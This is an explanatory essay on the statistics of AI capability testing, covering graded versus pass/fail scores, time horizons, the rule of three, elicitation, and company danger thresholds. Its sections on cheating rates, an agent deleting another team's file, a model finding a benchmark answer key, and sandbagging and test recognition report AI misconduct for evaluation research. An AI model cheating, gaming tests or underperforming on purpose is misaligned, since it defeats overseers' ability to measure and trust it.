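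Think of each verdict as a hidden score compared with a cut-off c. A "stretch" moves every score S towards or away from the cut-off in proportion to its distance:

S′ = c + k(S − c)

where k is a positive number. With a cut-off of 50 and k = 0.5, scores of 30, 46, 60 and 90 become 40, 48, 55 and 70. The best answer has become much worse, but the verdicts are still two fails and two passes. No number of extra answers would reveal the change, because a stretch never moves a score across the cut-off.

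Adding a third grade makes the stretch detectable. If scores below 35 count as "not met" and scores from 35 to 50 as "partly met", the original answers include one "not met" and the new ones include none. A stretch keeps only one point fixed, so it can't keep both cut-offs in place. Cole proves that three grades always rule out such a stretch if the hidden scores follow a normal distribution.

In the experiments, one fixed model graded another's answers to mathematics and science questions on seven criteria. Cole constructed 14 stretches, one for each criterion in each subject. All 14 changed the three-grade results but left the pass/fail results the same. With 1,024 answers and a stretch of 1.5, a statistical test detected the change at least 96.5% of the time. This is a best case because the test was given both distributions in advance.

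Some changes remain hidden. For example, an answer whose score falls from 90 to 70 still counts as fully meeting the criterion. More troubling, a confident style that impresses the grader can raise the score on every criterion just as a real improvement would, and even a continuous score can't distinguish the two. Cole built an example in which two models had identical grades but differed by about 18 percentage points in predicted accuracy. Detecting such a difference requires outside evidence, such as known correct answers. Cole looked for an exact case like this in ordinary training and didn't find one.

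Three grades can be more reliable than pass/fail, even though graders agree on them less often. The two raters in the earlier example, whose scores correlated at 0.80, agreed on about 80% of their yes-or-no answers, but those answers correlated at only 0.59. With three equally common grades, they would agree about 65% of the time and give opposite extremes only about 2% of the time, and their grades would correlate at 0.69.

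Pass/fail scoring is easier to defend for tasks that software can check, such as writing a program that must produce the right output, because nobody has to judge the answer and anyone can repeat the check. However, software may overlook faults that a person would notice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) score substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

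### Partial credit for milestones

Testers can also divide a task into milestones and give credit for each one. On the 20-step task, if an attempt ends at the first mistake, the average share of steps completed is

(p + p² + … + p^20) / 20

Models with step accuracies of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% get milestone scores of 20%, 40%, 61% and 90%. Their pass rates were 1%, 12%, 36% and 82%, so milestones make early progress much easier to see.

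*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) shows what partial credit can add. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, so a pass-or-fail score would rate all six the same. When staff graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

Scores based on milestones can also mislead. Someone has to choose the milestones and decide how much each is worth, and the steps may differ greatly in difficulty. A model that finds an unexpected route to the goal can miss credit for steps it didn't need. If a cyberattack has 19 easy steps and one very hard one, all equally weighted, a model that completes only the easy ones scores 95% without breaking in. That score would exaggerate what the model can do alone, though a skilled attacker might need help only with the easy steps.

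Very different models can also have the same average milestone score. On a 20-step task, one model might always stop after step 12, while another completes every step in 60% of attempts and fails immediately in the rest. Both average 60%, but only the second ever finishes the task. Testers should therefore report the share of attempts that complete every step alongside the milestone score.

### Success rates and their error bars

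A single attempt is a poor guide to what an AI agent can do. El Filali and Bedar point out that an agent may be unacceptable if it succeeds once but fails intermittently, and that some failures result from unclear instructions or broken test software. Running each task several times gives a success rate instead of a single pass or fail.

For n independent attempts with success rate p, the standard error is

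√(p(1 − p) / n)

and a range of about two standard errors either side gives a 95% confidence interval. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, however. METR describes how an agent using GPT-5 performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

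Suppose the mixed tasks each have a success rate of 50%. Two-thirds of the variation in results then lies between tasks, and the effective number of attempts is

total attempts / (1 + (m − 1) × 2/3)

where m is the number of attempts per task. If testers run 100 tasks six times each, their 600 attempts are worth only about 140 attempts at different tasks. The standard error is about 4.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 from the simple formula. Adding new tasks would reduce it more than repeating old ones.

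The same pattern affects how much an attacker gains by trying again. If every task had a 50% success rate, an agent given five tries would succeed at least once on 97% of them. With METR's pattern, the figure is about 66%, because retries don't help with tasks the agent always fails.

Error bars cover only chance. They don't account for weak elicitation or for a model that passes by cheating.

### How often models cheat

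Cheating is a good example of a question that needs a rate. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of attempts in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the full range:

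| Model | Cheating rate | Does it cheat? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Yes |

In 1,000 similar attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 8 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times. Someone choosing an agent to work unsupervised would want to know about this difference, but the yes-or-no column doesn't show it.

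The yes-or-no answer also depends on how many attempts testers run. By the formula ecologists use to calculate the chance of detecting an animal at a site, a model that cheats in 0.8% of attempts has about an 8% chance of being caught in 10 attempts, 55% in 100 and 98% in 500. A company that ran a short test could honestly report that it saw no cheating, while almost every model would get a "yes" if the test were long enough.

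The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has also measured cheating, which it defines as acting outside a test's permitted scope or against its explicit rules. According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), all five models that AISI examined in cybersecurity tests cheated at least once. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 attempts (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%.

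If those attempts were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would run from about 11% to 17%, which is narrow enough to distinguish its rate from Mythos Preview's but not from GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6%. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that searched for cheating may have missed some cases. Gray Swan used other tasks and a different definition, so its rates are not comparable with AISI's.

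Gray Swan's intervals are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the ranking could be due to chance. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained that way.

Even a precise average can hide differences between scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 averages 4%, as does a model that cheats in 4% of attempts in every scenario. The first could be a very bad choice for someone whose work resembles that one scenario. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, which helps users check for this.

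The rate also counts every case of cheating equally. In one test, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. That counts as one case, as would a trick that fooled the scoring software and harmed nobody. A graded severity scale would distinguish the two.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR's best-known measure avoids the upper limit of a success rate by asking how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and uses the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve to its results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success is

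1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it.

The task length at which a model has an even chance of success keeps rising after its pass rate has levelled off. A model with a step accuracy of 80% would have an even chance on a task of about 3 steps. At 90% the length is about 7 steps, at 95% about 14 and at 99% about 69. Raising step accuracy from 95% to 99% is a gain of only four points, but it makes the length about five times as great because mistakes fall from 5% to 1% of steps.

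A 50% cut-off is too low for users who need an agent to succeed nearly every time, so METR also reports 80% horizons. It doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and a few faulty ones would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect model couldn't reach 99%.

Models have repeatedly become too capable for the available tasks to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities.

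On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Its new set of tasks includes some that would take humans far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a human about a working week. The length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

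However, the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A chart of time horizons could show unusually fast progress while models pass through the easier range.

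The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people usually differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

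Time-horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Time horizons are therefore better for following a trend than for deciding whether a model is above or below a particular number of hours.

Most of METR's tasks also have clear goals that software can check, and models are weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. That result is clear enough for anyone hoping to use such designs today, but tracking further progress will require graded scores, because a count of useful designs would stay at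 zero while the models improved.

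## Showing that a model lacks a capability

A model that fails every attempt at a dangerous task may still be able to do it occasionally. A score of zero therefore sets only an upper limit on the model's success rate, and the limit falls as the number of attempts rises. A score of zero is informative only if the testers gave the model a fair chance to succeed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of failing all n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

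(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a model fails all n attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives it for small first trials of a treatment. After 0 successes in 20 attempts, the exact limit is about 14% and the rule of three gives 15%. After 0 in 300, both give about 1%.

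Doctors have the same problem with complications that they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. It advises using the rule only for more than 30 patients, because the approximation is poorer for small numbers.

A low success rate can still matter if people make many attempts. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999^1000). Yet a test of 300 attempts would miss this ability 74% of the time.

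| Failures in a row | Upper limit on success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 more attempts, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

A tester would need about 58,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that a model has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Whether such rare successes matter depends on the type of harm. An attacker can automate thousands of attempts to break into a computer, but someone who follows bad laboratory instructions may lose weeks on each failure.

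The attempts also have to be independent. If testers make six attempts at each of 50 tasks, and the model always gets the same result on a given task, the 300 failures provide only as much evidence as 50 independent ones. The upper limit on the model's success rate is then about 6% instead of 1%.

The upper limit is a poor estimate of the success rate. If model A fails 20 attempts and model B fails 3,000, their limits are 14% and 0.1%, but this doesn't show that A is 140 times as dangerous, because the limits differ only in how many attempts were made. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. They prefer to start from what is already known about the event, because different ways of assuming no prior knowledge give conflicting answers. After 0 successes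 in 20, for example, two standard versions of that assumption give average estimates of 4.5% and 2.4%.

### How ecologists estimate what they missed

Ecologists can estimate how often a survey misses a species by visiting each site several times, but nobody has managed to do the same for smuggled chips. To make this estimate, MacKenzie and colleagues use an occupancy model, which separates the chance that a species lives at a site (ψ) from the chance that one visit finds it if it lives there (p).

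If the chance p of detecting a species on one visit to a site where it lives is 30%, three visits to that site will all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³). If the species lives at half of all sites, a site with three blank visits still has a 26% chance of having it.

The model works from the full record of visits to each site. With 1 for "found" and 0 for "not found", the chance of the record 010 is

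ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

The record 000 can arise in two ways, because the species may be there and missed or may not be there at all:

ψ × (1 − p)³ + (1 − ψ)

A computer then finds the values of ψ and p that make all the records together most likely.

A rough estimate needs only arithmetic. Suppose ecologists visit 100 ponds three times each and find a toad once at 26 ponds, twice at 11 and three times at 2. If p is the chance of finding the toad on one visit to a pond where it lives, the expected ratio of ponds with two finds to ponds with one is p / (1 − p). Here the ratio is 11 / 26 = 0.42, so p is about 30%. In three visits, the ecologists would then find the toad at about 66% of the ponds where it lives. They found it at 39 ponds, so it probably lives at about 59. The full method gives 58.

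MacKenzie and colleagues tested the model on simulated surveys. With five or more visits per site and a detection rate of at least 30%, its estimates were close to the truth. They advise caution if the detection rate is below 15%, there are fewer than seven visits, and the model estimates that the species lives almost everywhere. In that case it is hard to tell from the data whether a site is empty or every visit missed the species. Even with an average of nine visits per site, the Maryland toad estimate of 49% had a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

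### Why repeated tests share blind spots

An ecologist who hears no toads at a pond may hear some on a second visit if the night is warmer, because toads call more then. But an AI model's second attempt usually has the same instructions, tools and limits as its first, so if one of these prevents the model from succeeding, it will do so every time.

The occupancy model also estimates the detection rate from sites with mixed results, where some surveys find the species and others miss it. A single AI model that fails every attempt provides no mixed results. Its failures are equally consistent with a model that lacks the ability and a test that can't detect the ability, and more attempts can't distinguish the two.

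*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example of test software making a capable model appear to fail. The software for RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 cybersecurity questions, stops a model's output at the first line break. The language model Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the software cut it off before it answered. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. The rule of three, applied to 30,000 blank answers, would have put the model's success rate below 0.01%.

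Testers can look for such faults by running the same test on a model known to have the ability. That check could have missed the fault here, because the line break caused problems for only one of the ten models in the audit. Reading a few of the outputs would have exposed it. Varying the instructions, tools and software between attempts also helps, because it makes the attempts more independent of one another.

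### Weak elicitation

Qwen3.6's blank answers came from a fault in the test software, and such faults are common. Berriche and colleagues examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found 15 kinds of problem. A limit on answer length lowered one model's score by 81 points. When the researchers gave every model the same corrected set-up, nine of the ten moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

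A wrong answer key can also make a correct answer count as a failure. The researchers checked 998 questions on which most models disagreed with the key, and confirmed that the key was wrong for 238 of them. The error rate across all questions is probably much lower, because they checked only questions that seemed likely to have errors.

A test can run correctly and still fail to show the best a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a page that records the history of the company's safety framework, includes an admission from October 2024 that some tests "lacked some basic elicitation techniques". The two examples it gave were taking the best of several answers from the model (best-of-N) and asking the model to reason in steps before answering (chain-of-thought prompting).

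Accounts differ on how much this mattered. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which it published the same day, mentioned only that testers might have got "slightly better" performance. But an Anthropic employee who worked on the policy wrote in a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that under-elicitation had been significant. The employee added that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

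That is a reasonable defence of a "no" if the testers know how far below the threshold the model is. But Anthropic conceded in its own review that its tests in one area were not designed to establish a sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds, so the margin has probably shrunk since the review.

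### Too little computing power

Testers usually limit the number of tokens a model may use on each attempt. Hard tasks need more tokens, so a low limit stops models from finishing the tasks that matter most for a dangerous capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

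AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs to do it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on cybersecurity tasks that take a human about 2 hours. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens extended this to tasks of about 14 hours. If a capability threshold were set at eight hours, the same models would reach it only with the larger budget.

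More computing doesn't always help. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and averaged the gains:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
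| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are unsurprising, since their usual budgets were already large and the researchers less than doubled them. But HealthBench results barely changed even though its budget rose more than 600-fold. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. Extra computing can also stop helping in cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that gained almost nothing on one set of hacking tasks when its budget rose from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens.

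Testers can check whether they stopped too soon by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. McFadyen and colleagues divide the difference by log₁₀(2), or 0.301, to estimate the gain from a tenfold increase in budget. They treat a gain below 1 point as a plateau. A model that rises from 40% to 41% over the last doubling is gaining 3.3 points per tenfold increase, so its score is a lower bound.

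By this measure, all ten models that AISI tested on its narrow cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the 20-hour attack, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low score. A low score that has levelled off is much better evidence of a missing ability than one that is still rising, although the model might still score higher with different tools.

A score of zero at both budgets could mean that the model lacks the ability or that both budgets are far too small. Milestone scores can help tell these apart.

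### Tasks that don't match the threat

A model's failure at one kind of task is weak evidence that it would fail at another. Berriche and colleagues found that over 95% of the questions in four of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks they examined tested knowledge, while over 95% of those in a fifth tested analysis. A model that did badly on the four knowledge benchmarks could still be good at analysing an unfamiliar system.

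*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing tasks by working backwards from the decision. Suppose an official has to decide whether to allow a model that might help software developers attack the power station where they work. These developers can already program and know the site, so the model's skill at programming and at researching the site from outside matters little. But they don't know how to move between computers inside the network without setting off alarms. A model that can do this would be dangerous even if it fails at outside research, and a general hacking test might miss the danger.

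Making a test realistic can conflict with other aims. If testers use a known software flaw, a model with internet access may look up the answer. If they cut off the internet, the test no longer resembles a real attack, since real attackers have it. A failure without internet access is therefore weak evidence of what the model could do for an attacker. Gekker and colleagues don't offer a single solution, but running both versions would at least show how much internet access helps the model.

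### Models that recognise a test or hold back

A model can also fail a test by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call "sandbagging". This is the hardest cause of false absence to rule out, because the model may perform worse only when someone is testing it.

Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. Depending on the model, they rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors.

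These figures measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of the records from one alignment test. The rate of recognition could be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found little effect in models with openly available weights, while Aranguri and Bloom found that recognition made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. More refusals could produce a false absence in a test of dangerous help, since the same model might refuse less in real use. Recognition can also raise a score. Claude Opus 4.6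 once guessed which web-research benchmark it was taking and found the answer key.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested ways to detect models that hold back. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden ability, while better prompts did not do so reliably.

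The training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less to someone who only wants to know what the model can do. If one demonstration is enough to turn failures into successes, an attacker who can train the model could do the same, and a "no" would be misleading whatever caused the failures. However, the experiment used models that people had trained to underperform, and a model that learned to do so by itself might be harder to correct.

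Sometimes a test gives no result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A yes-or-no record cannot include this outcome, and anyone who enters it as "no" reports an absence that the test did not establish.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

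Developers may test a model with a thousand requests before millions of people use it. If none of the requests produces a harmful answer, the rule of three gives only an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of harmful answers, however close the model came to giving one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same tests by measuring how close each request came to producing a harmful answer.

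A single answer either contains harmful instructions or doesn't, but each request has a probability of producing them, even if the model almost always refuses. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. A developer can calculate it directly for a particular piece of text, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To estimate the probability for a broader range of answers, the developer has to run the same request many times.

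Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds. The researchers found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithm of this minimum probability then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when the number of requests increases tenfold. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, one request in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have at least 1.7%. Someone who finds a request with a probability of 1.7% and repeats it would succeed about once in 60 tries.

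Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, with requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones. Forecasts that are too low are the more serious error because they falsely reassure developers.

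A forecast within a factor of ten is imprecise but still useful for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. The larger weakness is that the method assumes future requests will resemble the test requests, but attackers change their approach when one fails. The forecast also depends on only ten values, so it can change with a different sample of requests. The method would be expensive for long tasks such as a cyberattack, because the tester would have to run each one many times to estimate its probability.

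### What to report with a "no"

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a study finds no side effects, medical reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A capability test needs the same kinds of information, plus some specific to AI. The table gives an invented example.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Attempts and tasks | No successes in 300 attempts, six at each of 50 tasks |
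| Upper limit on the success rate | 6% if attempts at one task always agree, 1% if they are independent |
| Partial progress | The best attempt completed 7 of 20 steps |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt; milestone scores had stopped rising |
| Elicitation | Step-by-step reasoning, best of ten answers, training on one demonstration |
| Check of the set-up | A model known to have the skill passed 45 tasks; 1% of answers were blank or unreadable |
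| Match to the threat | Internet access allowed; no tasks inside a company network |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | It mentioned being tested in 4% of attempts |

A reader of this example could accept that the model rarely succeeds at such tasks alone, but would also see that the test gives no evidence about attacks from inside a company network. Reporting only "no" would leave out both how strong the result is and what the test didn't cover.

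Some of these details could help an attacker, particularly the tasks and the best prompts. Testers can withhold those and still publish the number of attempts, the budget and the share of unusable answers.

Testers should record "inconclusive" instead of "no" if the score was still rising when the budget ran out, or if the model known to have the skill also failed. AISI is trying to make part of this judgement routine by working out the smallest budget that gives an informative result. It checks whether extra computing still lets a model solve harder tasks. A budget is large enough only when extra computing no longer helps in this way.

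## Deciding when a model has crossed a danger threshold

A company's safety framework attaches duties, such as stronger filters or tighter security, to each capability threshold. A tester can record a result as "inconclusive", but the company has to decide whether those duties apply. It therefore reduces test scores, trials with experts and its own judgement to one verdict on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

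### How Anthropic reaches a verdict on biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model's tests and safeguards. In it, the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2.

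Evidence from automated tests is the easiest to collect, but recent models pass most of them. Anthropic therefore also runs trials in which people attempt a demanding project with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results for the next model, Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the participants' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was.

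The time saved suggests that the model crossed the threshold, but the feasibility scores suggest that it didn't. Anthropic has no published formula for combining them, and it decided that the model had not crossed. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the verdict. His complaint is fair because, without a stated cut-off, outsiders can't tell how close the model came or whether Anthropic will apply the same standard to the next one.

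Under Anthropic's current policy, specialists draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. A "yes" on CB-1 commits Anthropic to filters, access controls, searches for ways around the filters, and security against theft. A "yes" on CB-2 would require protections at least as strong for more uses of the model.

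### Thresholds at three companies

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helping people with basic training; replacing rare experts | High: helping novices make known weapons. Critical: helping experts make new ones | Helping attackers with low to medium resources |
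| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical | One threshold |
| AI research | Replacing all its researchers, or doubling the pace of progress | High: like giving every researcher a skilled assistant. Critical: full automation, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Substantially faster progress; automating any research team |
| Early-warning level | None at present | None separate, though High comes before Critical | Alert thresholds |

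The same speedup in AI progress can cross one company's threshold but not another's. A developer whose rate of progress had tripled would be above Anthropic's threshold for AI research but below the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially" without giving a number.

Anthropic's list also had no cyber threshold, even though the company said that Mythos 5.1 and its sister model had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. It does restrict cyber uses in other ways. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough to include, but thinks a company has to deal with them in practice.

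Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its danger thresholds, to flag a model that might reach the danger threshold before the next round of tests. This creates a graded scale with three levels: below the alert threshold, between the two thresholds, and at or above the danger threshold. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the danger threshold, which gave the company time to prepare.

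Anthropic's 2023 policy included something similar, a sixfold safety margin, which the company dropped in October 2024. Anthropic says in its current policy only that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds "may be sensible".

### The original if-then design

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter sets of safeguards if its models reached certain capabilities. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

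In the policy, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had also hoped other developers would copy the policy, and that a crossed threshold would provide evidence to persuade them and governments to act. The first hope partly came true when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

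An if-then promise works only if someone can tell when its condition has been met. Anthropic first used tests that it specified in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, so a model with unclear results would be treated as having crossed the threshold.

### The zone of ambiguity

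That rule led Anthropic to introduce ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, though it couldn't prove that a model had crossed the threshold for biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, because someone who can answer questions about laboratory work may still fail in a laboratory.

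Anthropic supported a large trial of real laboratory work, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials end. The system cards for Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten weeks apart. At that pace, two newer models would come out during a six-month trial.

We can picture the evidence about whether a model is dangerous as a scale with two cut-offs. Below the lower one, the evidence rules the danger out, and above the upper one, it shows that the danger is real. Anthropic calls the range in between the "zone of ambiguity". A yes-or-no verdict has to classify every model in that range as either dangerous or not.

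Treating an uncertain result as a "yes" is sensible for a company choosing its own filters, since a mistake mainly leads to some unnecessary expense and some blocked requests. It is much less useful for persuading a government to restrict a whole industry, because "we can't rule it out" is weak evidence of danger. Anthropic concluded that its uncertainty had weakened the case for wider action, which the thresholds were partly meant to support.

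### Ruling out the AI-research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6

The threshold for AI research caused similar trouble. In early 2026 it was called AI R&D-4, and a model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

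The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer help decide whether it had crossed the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. People who use a model every day notice weaknesses that tests miss. But these 16 worked for the company that would have to act on a "yes", and their answers are hard for anyone else to check.

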